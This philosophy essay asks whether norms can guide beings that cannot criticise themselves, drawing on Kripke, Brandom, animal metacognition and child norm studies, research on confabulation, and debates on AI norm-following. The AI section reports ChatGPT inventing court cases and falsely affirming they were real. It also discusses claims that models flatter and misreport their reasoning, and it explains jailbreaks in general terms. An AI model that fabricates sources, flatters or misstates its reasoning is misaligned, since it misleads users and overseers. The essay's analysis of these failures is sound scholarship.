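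This describes the correcting clerk's history well. The teacher who drilled him in carrying when he was seven knew the norm, so the norm helps explain his habit even if he had no thought of it, and that is more than conformity. But the norm explains the habit by way of the teacher, just as a clock strikes on the quarter-hour because its maker wanted it to. A defender of the reflection requirement can say that the norm guided the teacher, who then shaped the boy, and that it began to guide the boy only when he could judge his own sums.

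An opponent will repeat the objection about unused capacities, because the boy writes the same digits by the same steps before and after he learns to judge them.

Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explains the rule-governed moves and transitions that, on his view, give words their meaning. A second difficulty is that if children acquire norms only from people who already have them, nobody could have trained the first trainers. Natural selection could have given early humans some shared patterns of behaviour, as it gave bees their dance, but this does not explain how anyone came to regard a departure from a pattern as a mistake.

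### Kripke's sceptic and Brandom's scorekeepers

Any finite course of training fits more than one rule. Saul Kripke built a sceptical argument on this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out. Suppose a new clerk has only ever added numbers below 57. Her supervisor asks for 68 plus 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant quaddition, which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so she should have answered 5. Her earlier answers fit both hypotheses.

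The sceptic allows her to cite any fact about her past behaviour or her mind. If she cites a rule that she remembers from school, he gives the words of that rule a deviant interpretation too. If she cites her disposition to answer 125, he replies that her dispositions cover only numbers small enough for her to handle, and that they show what she will answer rather than what she ought to. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain rule-following by dispositions alone, as McHugh and Way suggest one might, or by the history that produced those dispositions.

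Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about the clerk makes it true that she means addition. On the solution Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, people may still say that she means addition as long as her answers agree with theirs often enough. Considered apart from any community, she could not count as following a rule correctly or incorrectly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* points out that Kripke was presenting only Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, reports that early critics accused Kripke of neglecting the remarks in which Wittgenstein then dissolves the paradox.

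Agreement does not seem enough to make an answer correct. The clerks whose supervisor always praised 91 would all agree and still be wrong. It is hard to see how Kripke's solution explains their shared mistake, even though he did not define the right answer as the one most people give.

Robert Brandom, who developed many of Sellars's ideas, tried to improve on them in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He argues that norms exist in a practice where people treat what others do as correct or incorrect, which they can do before anyone has stated a rule. In his example, members of a community may enter a certain hut only if they display a particular kind of leaf. The others beat anyone who enters without one, and so treat the entry as a breach. Brandom rejects the view that norms are at bottom explicit rules, because it leads to a regress of interpretations, and the view that they are regularities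 in behaviour, because any stretch of behaviour fits many regularities.

On Brandom's view, people in conversation hold one another to account by keeping track of what each speaker is committed to and entitled to say. If the correcting clerk accepts the three figures in the column, a colleague can hold him to a total of 101, even if he has written 91 and the rest of the office agrees with him. She distinguishes between what he thinks follows and what really follows. Others can hold her to account in turn, and nobody's assessment is final, including the majority's, so the whole office can be wrong. The view also distinguishes a speaker from a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" at red things, since the parrot doesn't grasp what the remark commits it to.

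Brandom's critics can ask what distinguishes a sanction from a beating. People may punish someone who doesn't deserve it, and whether a punishment is deserved is already a question about norms. Brandom accepts this and doesn't try to reduce norms to anything else. His account therefore describes how norms work among people who have them, but does little to explain how creatures without norms could acquire them.

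### Whether other people's criticism is enough

On Brandom's view, norms depend on criticism, but the critic and the person criticised can be different people. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held a related view about rules. Musschenga (2015), in *Moral Animals and Moral Responsibility*, explains that Hart uses three conditions to tell a rule from a mere habit: departures from the rule attract criticism, people accept a departure as a good reason for the criticism, and they regard the rule as binding. Musschenga drops the second condition when he applies the test to animals, because only creatures with language can give reasons. He keeps the other two, since a gesture or a cry can express disapproval.

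Musschenga discusses researchers who distinguish two kinds of bystander in a group of apes. When an adult hurts an infant, one kind attacks the adult simply because the infant screamed, while the other reacts to the mistreatment itself. Only the second seems to be criticising the adult, because its disapproval is a response to what the adult did.

If the clerks in an office checked one another's sums but never their own, they would still find most of their mistakes. A clerk whose colleague reports the same mistake three times might start writing down his carried digits, changing his method without having questioned it. Whether arithmetic guides him depends on how he takes the report. If he changes only because his colleague's disapproval is unpleasant, her understanding of arithmetic steers him much as a rider steers a horse. If he changes because he sees from her report that his totals were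 wrong, he is judging his own work by a standard, which is self-criticism even though she supplied the evidence.

It is therefore hard to describe a clerk who understands other people's criticism but cannot criticise himself. He already uses the standard when he checks a colleague's page, so to criticise himself he only has to recognise that a page is his own. Criticism by others may well be how people learn to criticise themselves, as Sellars thought, and it can keep their conduct in order until they do. But a being that could never learn to criticise itself would depend completely on its critics. They cannot correct a mistake that does not show on the page, such as trusting the porter because he is good company, and it could not resist them when they were wrong. If a supervisor insists on 91 when the answer is 101, a clerk who can check his own reasoning can tell him the right answer, whereas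 one who can only be trained will learn to write 91.

If Musschenga is right, a being of this kind would also lack responsibility for what it does. He argues that people are responsible even for their habits because they can deliberately intervene in them, whereas animals can interrupt a habit but not deliberately. Others could train such a being but would have no grounds for blaming it.

A defender of the reflection requirement could fall back on a social version, on which a norm can guide someone only if somebody in the practice can criticise his actions by that norm. Arithmetic could then have guided the correcting clerk when he was seven, because his teacher could already question his way of carrying, even though he could not. But this version is too generous, because arithmetic does not guide a calculator, even though its users can criticise its display. The defender would have to add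 that whoever is criticised must be able to take the criticism as showing a mistake, which brings back a small part of the self-criticism that the social version was meant to replace.

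## Experiments on animals, children and adults

Philosophers on both sides of the debate over the reflection requirement have argued about imaginary creatures, such as one that corrects wrong digits but could never question its method. Some real animals and young children may be similar, and could be counterexamples to the requirement. Adults have the capacity for self-criticism, so experiments on them instead test whether the reasons people give for their actions are the ones that led them to act.

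### Declining a hard test

A student may skip an exam question because she can't remember the answer. Psychologists give animals a similar choice in opt-out designs. They train an animal on a task that it sometimes gets wrong, then add an option to decline a trial in return for something safe, such as a smaller reward or an easier problem. If the animal keeps track of how well it is doing, it should mostly decline the trials it would have failed.

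J. David Smith and colleagues published the first such study of an animal, a bottlenosed dolphin, in 1995. Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, describes how the dolphin learned to press one paddle after a tone of 2,100 Hz and another after any lower tone, down to 1,200 Hz. It made more mistakes as the lower tones approached 2,100 Hz. The researchers then added a third paddle, which replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin rarely pressed it after very low tones, but did so more often as the tones neared 2,100 Hz. Smith's group saw the same pattern in monkeys that had to judge how densely dots filled a box on a screen. Smith, Shields and Washburn (2004), in *The comparative psychology of uncertainty monitoring and metacognition*, found results like these nearly identical to those of people doing the same tasks.

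But a tone of 2,090 Hz is hard for the dolphin every time, so the dolphin could have learned that the first two paddles seldom earn a reward after tones in a certain range, without noticing anything about itself. Memory tests are less open to this explanation, because an animal may remember a picture on one trial and forget the same picture on another.

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested the memory of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw a picture and then waited. The memory test was to pick that picture out of a set of four. On two-thirds of the trials, the monkey could choose whether to take the test, after the wait but before the set appeared. On the remaining third, it had to take the test. A correct answer earned a favourite food, while declining always earned a less popular one.

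The forced tests provide a baseline. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60 per cent of trials and guesses among the four on the rest. Its accuracy on forced tests will be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70 per cent. If it declines tests at random, it will also be right on 70 per cent of the tests it chooses to take. If it declines whenever it has forgotten, it will get nearly all of them right. So if accuracy is higher on chosen tests than on forced ones, something connected with memory must be affecting the choice.

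Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take. When he showed them no picture to remember, they overwhelmingly declined the test, and they declined more often after long waits than after short ones. One monkey met his criteria in every condition and the other in all but one. Hampton tested only two monkeys, but Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, found that monkeys still declined selectively when the test was changed in several ways. In the more recent *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, six monkeys judged their memory accurately both during the wait and at the time of the test.

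### What the animals might be responding to

Hampton distinguishes private grounds for declining, which are available only to the animal, from public ones, which an observer could also use. A supervisor who sees that a column has forty figures can predict that the clerk will make a mistake, but she can't check whether he still remembers a subtotal. Hampton argued that public grounds could explain most opt-out results. An animal may have learned which sounds or pictures seldom bring a reward. It may react to its own hesitation, which tends to accompany errors. Or, if the test and the opt-out appear together, it may choose the opt-out because it has no strong inclination towards any answer. Each of these could explain what the dolphin did.

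Later designs excluded some of these explanations. Smith's group showed two monkeys four shapes in a row, then a single shape that the monkeys had to classify as old or new. Monkeys, like people, remember the first and last items of a list best, and when the shape was old, these two declined the trial most often if it came from the middle of the list. Nothing about the shape on the screen revealed its place in the list. But one monkey, Baker, also often declined trials with new shapes, although he was good at them. Hampton suggests that Baker may have been slow on these trials and reacted to his own slowness.

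Kornell and colleagues had monkeys bet tokens on an answer after giving it but before learning whether it was right. The monkeys bet more on right answers, and continued to do so when the task changed from perception to memory. Competition between responses can't explain this, because the monkeys had already answered when they bet. However, slow answers were more often wrong and more often followed by small bets, so the monkeys could have used their own response times as a cue.

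In the 2001 study, the monkeys decided before the test appeared, and the pictures changed every day. Hampton concluded tentatively, by elimination, that they were introspecting. Hampton (2019) still thinks some of what monkeys do in these experiments appears to be based on introspection of private states.

Crystal (2019) calls the higher accuracy on chosen tests "accuracy divergence" and discusses attempts to explain such data without metacognition. One treats the strength of a memory as a signal like any other. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to the monkey and the safe food is worth 0.6. The monkey does best to take the test whenever its chance of being right is above 60 per cent. Rewards could train it to take the test when the signal is strong and decline when it is weak. The signal would have to vary with the monkey's chance of success, but the monkey wouldn't have to think of the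 signal as showing how well it remembers.

*Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (2010) reports an experiment that made this kind of learning harder by withholding rewards after individual trials. Both people and monkeys still declined the most difficult trials. Rewards attached to particular stimuli are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though the paper adds that the monkeys' monitoring need not involve full self-awareness or consciousness.

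*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) summarises a more general explanation that Carruthers developed with Williams. On this view, an uncertain animal may simply assess a risk, or feel anxious and react to the anxiety. Ignorance may make it curious, so that it looks around. Carruthers thinks that such an animal isn't representing its own mind. Proust agrees that it needs no concept of a mind, but she thinks that feelings of uncertainty and of knowing help it control its own thinking, and that this is enough to count as metacognition.

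It is hard to think of a choice by a monkey that Proust's view would predict and Carruthers's would not. The developmental psychologist Josef Perner describes the underlying difficulty as distinguishing a creature that is uncertain from one that knows it is uncertain. The reflection requirement doesn't depend on which view is right, because on both views the monkey avoids a test it would probably fail and does not judge that its way of remembering is unsound.

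Experiments on the brain show that monitoring can be impaired without impairing the performance it monitors. When researchers disrupted part of the lateral prefrontal cortex in monkeys, the monkeys became worse at judging their own accuracy but performed the original task as well as before. In one of these studies, the monkeys used their response times as a cue only while the region was disrupted, so they seem to have relied on a public sign when the private one was missing.

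These monkeys partly resemble the clerk whose injury destroys only his capacity for self-criticism. They show that a skill can survive damage to the system that checks it. However, matching a picture doesn't require understanding why an answer is wrong, and Boyle's view implies that the clerk could not keep that understanding after his injury.

Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their own cognitive processes. This monitoring can be mistaken, as it can in people. For example, high-contrast pictures made monkeys more confident without making them more accurate. Opt-out experiments are therefore good evidence that an animal can be sensitive to its own likely errors without showing any sign of self-criticism. They don't show that a norm guides the animal, because declining at the right moments also gets it more food. Like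 Hurley's rats, the monkey may treat a wrong answer only as one that brings no reward.

### Looking again

An uncertain animal can also look for more information. In an experiment Call and Carpenter introduced in 2001, an ape must choose one of several opaque tubes, only one of which contains food. The ape watches the experimenter put the food in on some trials but not others. It can bend down and look through the tubes before choosing, and apes do this more often when they have not seen where the food went.

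Competition between responses might explain this, since an ape that knows where the food is may reach for it before doing anything else. If so, better food should make it reach sooner and look less. But Call found that apes looked more when the food was better, even when they already knew where it was. When looking took more effort, they looked less often when they didn't need to, but still looked when they did. Subias and colleagues remain cautious, because apes may simply enjoy looking at good food.

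O'Madagain and colleagues came closer to testing self-criticism. They let chimpanzees and children choose between two boxes after seeing through a window in each that one held a larger reward. They then turned the boxes to show a second view through lenses that magnified or shrank the rewards, so the rejected box might now seem to hold the larger one. When the second view conflicted with their first choice, chimpanzees and five-year-olds, but not three-year-olds, looked into the boxes from above before choosing again.

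The researchers conclude that great apes may rationally monitor their own decisions. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* makes the stronger claim that apes can sometimes trace their uncertainty to missing information, work out how to get it, and revise their beliefs accordingly. But a chimpanzee that looks again may be thinking only about which box has more food, just as the clerk at the empty cupboard could think only about the van and the porter. To show self-criticism, an ape would have to change how it chooses after being repeatedly misled, for example by distrusting its first look through a window in a new task.

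Such an ape would not need private evidence. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty*, three chimpanzees working at a touchscreen moved a hand back and forth between the options more often as the choices got harder. Anyone can see this wavering, so on Hampton's account it is a public cue. Whether a cue is private or public matters for showing introspection but much less for self-criticism, since the questioning clerk's crossed-out totals were also public.

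Capuchin monkeys have done less well than apes. In one experiment they peered into bent tubes even though they could never see the food that way. This pointless checking resembles the behaviour of the *Sphex* wasp, which Carruthers uses in *Animals and Rational Agency* as an example of behaviour too rigid to involve belief.

Fred Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex Story*, traced the anecdote to its origin and found it overstated. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported the repetition in 1879, after moving one wasp's cricket about forty times. But he also found wasps in another colony that dragged the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions. Keijzer followed the experiments up to 1985 and concluded that their results had always been mixed and that endless repetition was not the rule. Cognitive scientists kept retelling the story without the exceptions.

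Carruthers may still be right that belief requires flexible behaviour, but the wasp is a poor illustration. The corrected story doesn't show that she criticises herself. If she drops a useless check, a simple tendency for responses to fade with repetition would be enough to explain it. Even a wasp that repeated the check forever wouldn't show that wasps are rigid in general because, as Hurley argued, an animal may be flexible in one part of its life and not in another.

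### Children who correct a puppet

Experiments on animals usually reward the right response, so it is hard to tell whether the animal cares about anything except the reward. In *The Sources of Normativity* (2008), Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello avoided this problem by studying children's reactions to somebody else's mistake. An experimenter taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game with arbitrary rules. A puppet then asked to join in and did something wrong in that game. In a control condition, the puppet did the same thing in a context where it was not a mistake.

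Children of both ages protested, criticised the puppet or tried to teach it more often when its action broke the rules, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly. The puppet moved the same way in both conditions, so the children can't have been objecting merely because they disliked the movement. They also gained nothing by objecting. These results are therefore better evidence of sensitivity to a norm, as opposed to a reward, than anything in the opt-out experiments.

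Later work supports this finding but complicates it. Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues (2022), in *Children Across Societies Enforce Conventional Norms but in Culturally Variable Ways*, tested 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies. Each child learned a sorting game and then watched another child play it. In all eight societies, children intervened more often when the other child seemed to break the rules than when the other child followed them, though how often and in what way they intervened varied. Marco Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, found that three-year-olds who saw an adult do something just once would protest when someone else then did it differently, if the adult's action had looked deliberate, even though no one had told them there was a rule. Young children evidently understand that an action can be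 wrong, but they also readily infer rules where none exist.

It is harder to say whether children criticise others before they criticise themselves. In a second experiment by O'Madagain and colleagues, a partner looked into the boxes and pointed to the one that seemed to hold more. Children of both ages tended to look again when the partner disagreed with their first choice, although the three-year-olds in the first experiment had not looked again when their own two views of the boxes conflicted. Chimpanzees, by contrast, rechecked when their own views conflicted but ignored a partner who disagreed. The three-year-olds' results fit Sellars's idea that people learn from others to correct themselves, but the evidence comes from only two tasks, and the lenses may have confused them.

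Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, asked children aged three to eight how they ought to divide stickers with another child. The children said that they and others should share equally, but only the seven- and eight-year-olds did so. A further group of three- to six-year-olds predicted, before dividing the stickers, that they would favour themselves, so the younger children probably did not mean to share and then give in to temptation. They said the norm applied to them and knew what they were going to do, but the norm had little effect on their behaviour. Like Coleridge's case, this shows that someone can state a norm that applies to them without being guided by it.

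Some self-directed reactions appear earlier. In *Guilt in Young Children*, Grazyna Kochanska and colleagues (2002) led children to think they had damaged a valuable object, and saw signs of discomfort in some who were not yet two. These children may have been criticizing themselves for doing something wrong, or they may only have expected an adult to be cross.

The findings suggest that children confidently criticise other people by about three and become better at questioning their own judgements over the next few years. A three-year-old who plays a game by its rules and sees when a puppet breaks them, but doesn't yet examine her own beliefs, seems to be guided by the rules. She would be a counterexample to the reflection requirement only if she also lacked the capacity for self-criticism, and the experiments don't show that. A child who can tell a puppet that it has made a mistake may well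 be able to see her own mistake when somebody points it out, as the three-year-olds with a partner seemed to do.

### Norms among chimpanzees

Chimpanzees can't explain what they object to, so researchers watch for bystanders who react when one animal mistreats another. Claudia Rudolf von Rohr, Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik drew the distinction, which Musschenga discusses, between bystanders who react to an infant's screams and those who react to its mistreatment. They assume that reacting to the mistreatment itself requires attributing mental states to others, which they think apes can do but monkeys can't. They believe chimpanzees may have what they call protosocial norms, though not the collective norms of people, who can share their indignation and act on it together.

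Von Rohr and colleagues (2015), in *Chimpanzees' Bystander Reactions to Infanticide*, later tested the idea by showing chimpanzees films of unfamiliar chimpanzees attacking an infant. The chimpanzees looked at these films far longer than at films of hunting, nut-cracking or fights between adult males, but they did not generally become more agitated. The researchers suggest that the chimpanzees may have detected a violation without caring much about strangers. They may also have looked longer simply because attacks on infants are unusual. The researchers argued against several explanations of this sort, but looking time alone can't distinguish surprise from disapproval.

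In *No Third-Party Punishment in Chimpanzees* (2012), Katrin Riedl and colleagues gave dominant chimpanzees a way to make stolen food fall out of the thief's reach. The chimpanzees did this when the thief had taken their own food, but not when it had taken another's, even if the victim was a relative. This counts against the idea that chimpanzees enforce a norm of property on each other's behalf. But people also leave many norms unenforced, and a chimpanzee could disapprove of a theft without punishing it.

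The philosopher Kristin Andrews thinks that researchers have demanded too much. In *Naïve Normativity* (2020), she names four capacities she considers the foundation for thinking about what one ought to do: identifying agents, distinguishing one's own group from others, learning the group's traditions, and responding to whether an act is appropriate. She finds preliminary evidence for all four in great apes. *In Search of Animal Normativity* (Evan Westra, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) proposes that biologists look for "normative regularities", which it defines as socially maintained patterns of conformity within a community. Biologists could document these patterns before deciding what goes on in the animals' minds.

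Laura Schlingloff and Richard Moore (2017), in *Do Chimpanzees Conform to Social Norms?*, are more sceptical, and doubt that norms are needed to explain the existing evidence. Chimpanzees might conform because they copy others or have learned to avoid a beating. Westra and Andrews's definition doesn't exclude these explanations, and isn't meant to. The definition is a sensible starting point for fieldwork, but finding a normative regularity would leave open whether a norm guides any individual chimpanzee.

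Musschenga's requirement that an animal regard the rule as binding is stricter, since it excludes obedience motivated by fear. He also objects to von Rohr and colleagues' demand for shared indignation. If he shouts at a stranger climbing his garden fence and his neighbours watch in silence, the norm is still social, because they tacitly approve and would do the same. Similarly, a group of chimpanzees might share a norm even if only the victim protests.

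Even an animal that has internalised a norm might be unable to reflect on it. Musschenga follows Mark Rowlands in distinguishing a moral subject, which can be motivated by moral reasons, from a moral agent, which can also examine them. On this view, an animal's reasons may be built into processes it cannot consciously access. Such an animal would be a counterexample to the reflection requirement. No experiment has identified one, since a researcher would have to show both that a chimpanzee holds back because an act is wrong and that it could never ask whether its own standards were sound.

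### Adults who misreport their reasons

Adults can explain what they did, but their explanations may be false. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed many experiments in which people did not mention something that had influenced them. In one, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer suggested it, nearly all denied that it could have made a difference.

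Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own choices by applying common beliefs about what usually influences choices, and are right when those beliefs happen to be true of the case. As evidence, they described experiments in which outsiders who had only heard about a situation guessed what would influence people in it. The outsiders' guesses closely matched the explanations given by people who had been in the situation, including the mistaken ones. Researchers have since used similar comparisons with observers to test AI systems.

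The stockings experiment is open to another interpretation. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, point out that people probably examined the pairs from left to right, comparing each with the best so far. If they preferred the most recent pair whenever it seemed at least as good, they would often end up with the last one. Position would then have influenced their choices through their judgements of quality. A shopper who said she chose the stockings for their quality would have correctly reported the immediate cause, though she would still be wrong about why they seemed better.

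More recent evidence suggests that people explain their choices more accurately when the choices require thought. In *Introspective Access to Value-Based Multi-Attribute Choice Processes*, Adam Morris and colleagues (2025) had people choose between options that differed in several respects and report how much weight they had given to each respect. The reports agreed fairly well with the weights the researchers inferred from the choices. Shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings have no good reason to find, so their errors may lead us to overestimate how often people are wrong about why they chose between options that really differ.

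### Choice blindness

*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, 2005) reported a more striking failure. The experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed about 13 per cent of these switches at once, and only about a quarter even when the count included switches they later said they had suspected. Otherwise they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

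Most participants who reported nothing seem to have missed the switch rather than kept quiet out of politeness, because when the experimenters described such a trick afterwards, most of them said that they would have spotted it. The effect extends beyond faces. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, had 180 supermarket customers taste pairs of jams or smell pairs of teas, then secretly gave them the one they liked less to sample again. Customers detected no more than a third of the switches. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a trick questionnaire to reverse people's answers about moral questions. Of 160 people, 69 per cent missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just said.

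Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the experiment with faces and again found that participants missed most switches. For some choices, however, an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had chosen, and they then detected 80 per cent of the switches. The interview might only have strengthened their memory of the chosen face, so the result doesn't prove that they gained access to their reasons. But it does show that a low detection rate measures what people do when they aren't trying, whereas the capacity version of the reflection requirement concerns what they can do.

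Nisbett and Wilson's experiments tested what people said about choices they had already made, so they don't show that reflection only produces explanations afterwards and doesn't guide people. A person can change a future choice by thinking about it, even if they are wrong about what caused an earlier one.

Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether thinking has this effect. They asked 140 people about political issues and secretly reversed some of their answers. Some participants only had to confirm the altered answers, while others also had to give arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the reversals. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their views had moved towards the altered answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had argued for them.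 A second experiment with 232 people found the same.

Giving reasons therefore changed what these people thought, even though the reasons had nothing to do with how they had formed their original views. This is evidence against Skinner's claim that such judgements have no influence, provided that the arguing itself made the difference and not just the extra time spent on the issue. It gives less support to the view that reflection keeps people faithful to their norms, because participants who argued for a position they had never held were using their critical abilities to defend a mistake, as Kornblith would have predicted.

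Like the errors Kornblith cites, these findings don't refute the reflection requirement, but they suggest that people who want to correct their own reasoning shouldn't rely on asking themselves why they did something. A shopper who learns about the stockings experiment can look at the pairs again in a different order and see whether she still prefers the same one.

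## Arguments about whether AI systems can be guided by norms

Developers now train some language models on written principles, such as a rule against falsely claiming to have checked a figure. Such a model may state the principle, apply it to new cases and cite it when explaining an answer. Philosophers disagree about whether the principle could guide the model, and some think the way developers build these systems already answers the question.

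### Sarma's two conditions

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that no system trained by reward can respond to norms, however capable it becomes. Sarma distinguishes norms from rules. A rule forbids a listed output, and a programmer can write it into a filter. A norm such as "do not assert what you lack evidence for" covers situations nobody has listed. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered yes. In Sarma's view, the lawyers mistook a system that produces likely text for one that could check its evidence.

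Sarma gives two conditions for being governed by norms, which are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The first, "incommensurability", is that the system has some boundaries that it never trades off against anything else, however large the gain. The second, "apophatic responsiveness", is that an alarm halts the system's processing when something threatens a boundary, even if continuing would bring the highest reward.

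Sarma argues that the alarm must work without inference, because otherwise it leads to a regress. Any finite system makes mistakes under load, so it needs a monitor. If the monitor has to infer that something has gone wrong, it relies on the capacity that may have failed. A second monitor would then have to check the first, a third would have to check the second, and so on. Sarma compares the alarm to the pain that makes someone pull a hand off a hot stove, and to a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a computer when its software hangs.

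Training by reward seems to rule out both conditions. Developers usually train a second network, the reward model, on people's rankings of answers and use it to grade the system's answers, so everything the raters care about is combined into one number. Sarma argues that if accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. The system also cannot halt, because a forbidden answer is only one with a low score, and the system moves on to whichever answer scores best.

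According to Sarma, the same problem affects every variant of the method. Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes refusal part of the score. Constitutional AI does too, with feedback from a model's own judgements under written principles. An external filter can block an answer, but it controls the system only from outside. If Sarma is right, flattery, invented facts and explanations that don't match the real reasoning are permanent features of these systems that more training could disguise but not remove.

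### Whether a trained network maximises a score

Sarma assumes that maximising an objective determines every internal state and output of the system. This is roughly true of training. But the reward model usually plays no part after training, and a network can generate text, one token at a time, without estimating how much reward the answer would earn.

Picking the most probable fragment is a kind of maximisation, but not the kind that matters here, though Sarma sometimes writes as if it were. A clerk who always writes the digit he thinks most likely to be right also maximises a probability, but that doesn't make him trade accuracy for praise. Many systems also pick fragments partly at random. Sarma replies that drawing a worse option by chance is different from stopping because the better-scoring one is forbidden. Sarma is right about that difference, but it doesn't show that the system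 was comparing rewards.

Training produces a policy, which assigns probabilities to the next fragment of any text. Suppose the trainers rewarded both accuracy and pleasing the user. The network might have learned to estimate the total reward for each answer, in which case it would make the trade-offs Sarma predicts. Or it might have learned a habit of writing "I haven't checked" whenever it hasn't checked. This habit doesn't involve estimating or comparing rewards, yet it could have led to just as much reward in training. Like Quine's two systems of grammar, the two policies could fit the same record. To tell which one a network has, researchers would have to look inside it or test it in situations that training did not cover.

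Sarma makes a very similar distinction in an appendix, in reply to the objection that people are optimisers too. Sarma argues that evolution selected for reproductive success, but the creatures it produced carry out adaptations that work by their own logic and do not track reproductive success from moment to moment. One could say the same of a network, since training selected for reward but the trained network carries out whatever habits training left. To resist this, Sarma would have to show that the network still tracks reward when it runs.

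Some neuroscientists describe everything the brain does as minimising a quantity called free energy. Sarma replies that the language of optimisation is flexible enough to redescribe any behaviour, so it can't settle what makes governance by norms possible. If so, describing a language model as maximising something doesn't settle it either.

If models weigh values on one scale, a model that ranks A as worse than B and B as worse than C should also rank A as worse than C. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using pairs drawn from seven kinds of violation. Each model was given 12 sets of pairs. The model's preferences fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, but in only 8 sets did it favour the higher-ranked option with a probability of at least 0.9 in every pair. Reversing the order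 of the options changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons.

These models' answers do not seem to have come from one fixed moral scale. The result doesn't refute Sarma, because a reward can depend on wording as well as moral content, and because the researchers measured the probability of the first fragment of each answer, before the model could reason. It also gives little support to Sarma's opponents, since a model can hardly be said to respect a boundary if its verdict depends on which option comes first.

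### Whether people meet the conditions

People probably don't meet the first condition. The correcting clerk adds each column once because he wants to get home, accepting a small risk of error to save time. An honest bookkeeper might falsify a total to save her child's life. Sarma holds that if a system gives up a boundary under enough pressure, it never had a boundary, only a heavily weighted preference. By that standard, norms would govern very few people.

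Sarma answers that a person who gives way still has the capacity to stop and has failed to use it, whereas a machine's failure is a mathematical necessity. But if people can fail while keeping the capacity, failures alone don't show that it is missing. Sarma relies on failures to show that language models lack it, including their weakness to "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. A fraudster's phone call can get a bank clerk to break the bank's rules, and nobody concludes that the clerk could never have followed them. The premise about maximisation is supposed to distinguish the clerk from the model, but Sarma has not established it.

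The questioning clerk doesn't meet the second condition, because no alarm interrupted her and she reached her verdict on her method by inference. The condition also seems too easy to meet. An engineer could give the calculator a circuit that computes every total twice and locks the display if the results differ. The circuit never trades this boundary for anything, draws no inferences and halts the machine at once. Sarma could reply that only a "normative mismatch" should trigger the alarm, and that the circuit detects only a difference between numbers. But that reply assumes the sensitivity to norms that the two conditions were supposed to explain.

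Like the regress of deliberation, Sarma's regress shows that some checks must operate without a further check, but not that those checks have to resemble reflexes.

*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) explains jailbreaks differently. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and attackers write prompts that set these norms against one another. Millière thinks people resist such manipulation better because they can deliberate about which norm matters more in the circumstances, whereas current training gives models only shallow dispositions. He found that the reasoning models of the time had not overcome the problem. On this account, models lack a capacity for reflection, but the account leaves open whether a different kind of training could supply it.

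### Acting from a principle

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) make the most developed case on the other side in *Artificial Persons*. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who counted anyone with two "moral powers" as a person for the purposes of political justice. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand and apply principles of justice and to act from them, not merely in accordance with them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of one's own good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires feelings, so an AI system without phenomenal consciousness could in principle have both. They don't think any current system has either power, or that either will emerge unless developers deliberately design for it.

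Rawls required citizens to act from fair principles because he wanted to exclude those who obey them only while it suits them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude from this that acting from a principle depends on how robust the commitment is, meaning whether the agent would keep to the principle in other circumstances, including those in which it would gain by breaking it. Researchers could test this by putting an AI system in a simulated democracy, sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and seeing whether it upheld the same principles. They could also look inside the system for evidence that the principles were causing its choices. Nobody can check human motives this thoroughly, and Kant doubted that people can be certain even of their own.

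Howells-Whitaker and Lazar find "considerable normative competence" in current models. They say that models can explain the main moral theories well enough to pass a graduate examination, pick out what matters in an unfamiliar case, and regulate their behaviour by long constitutional documents. They also say that models are more consistent than typical people when the framing of a case changes.

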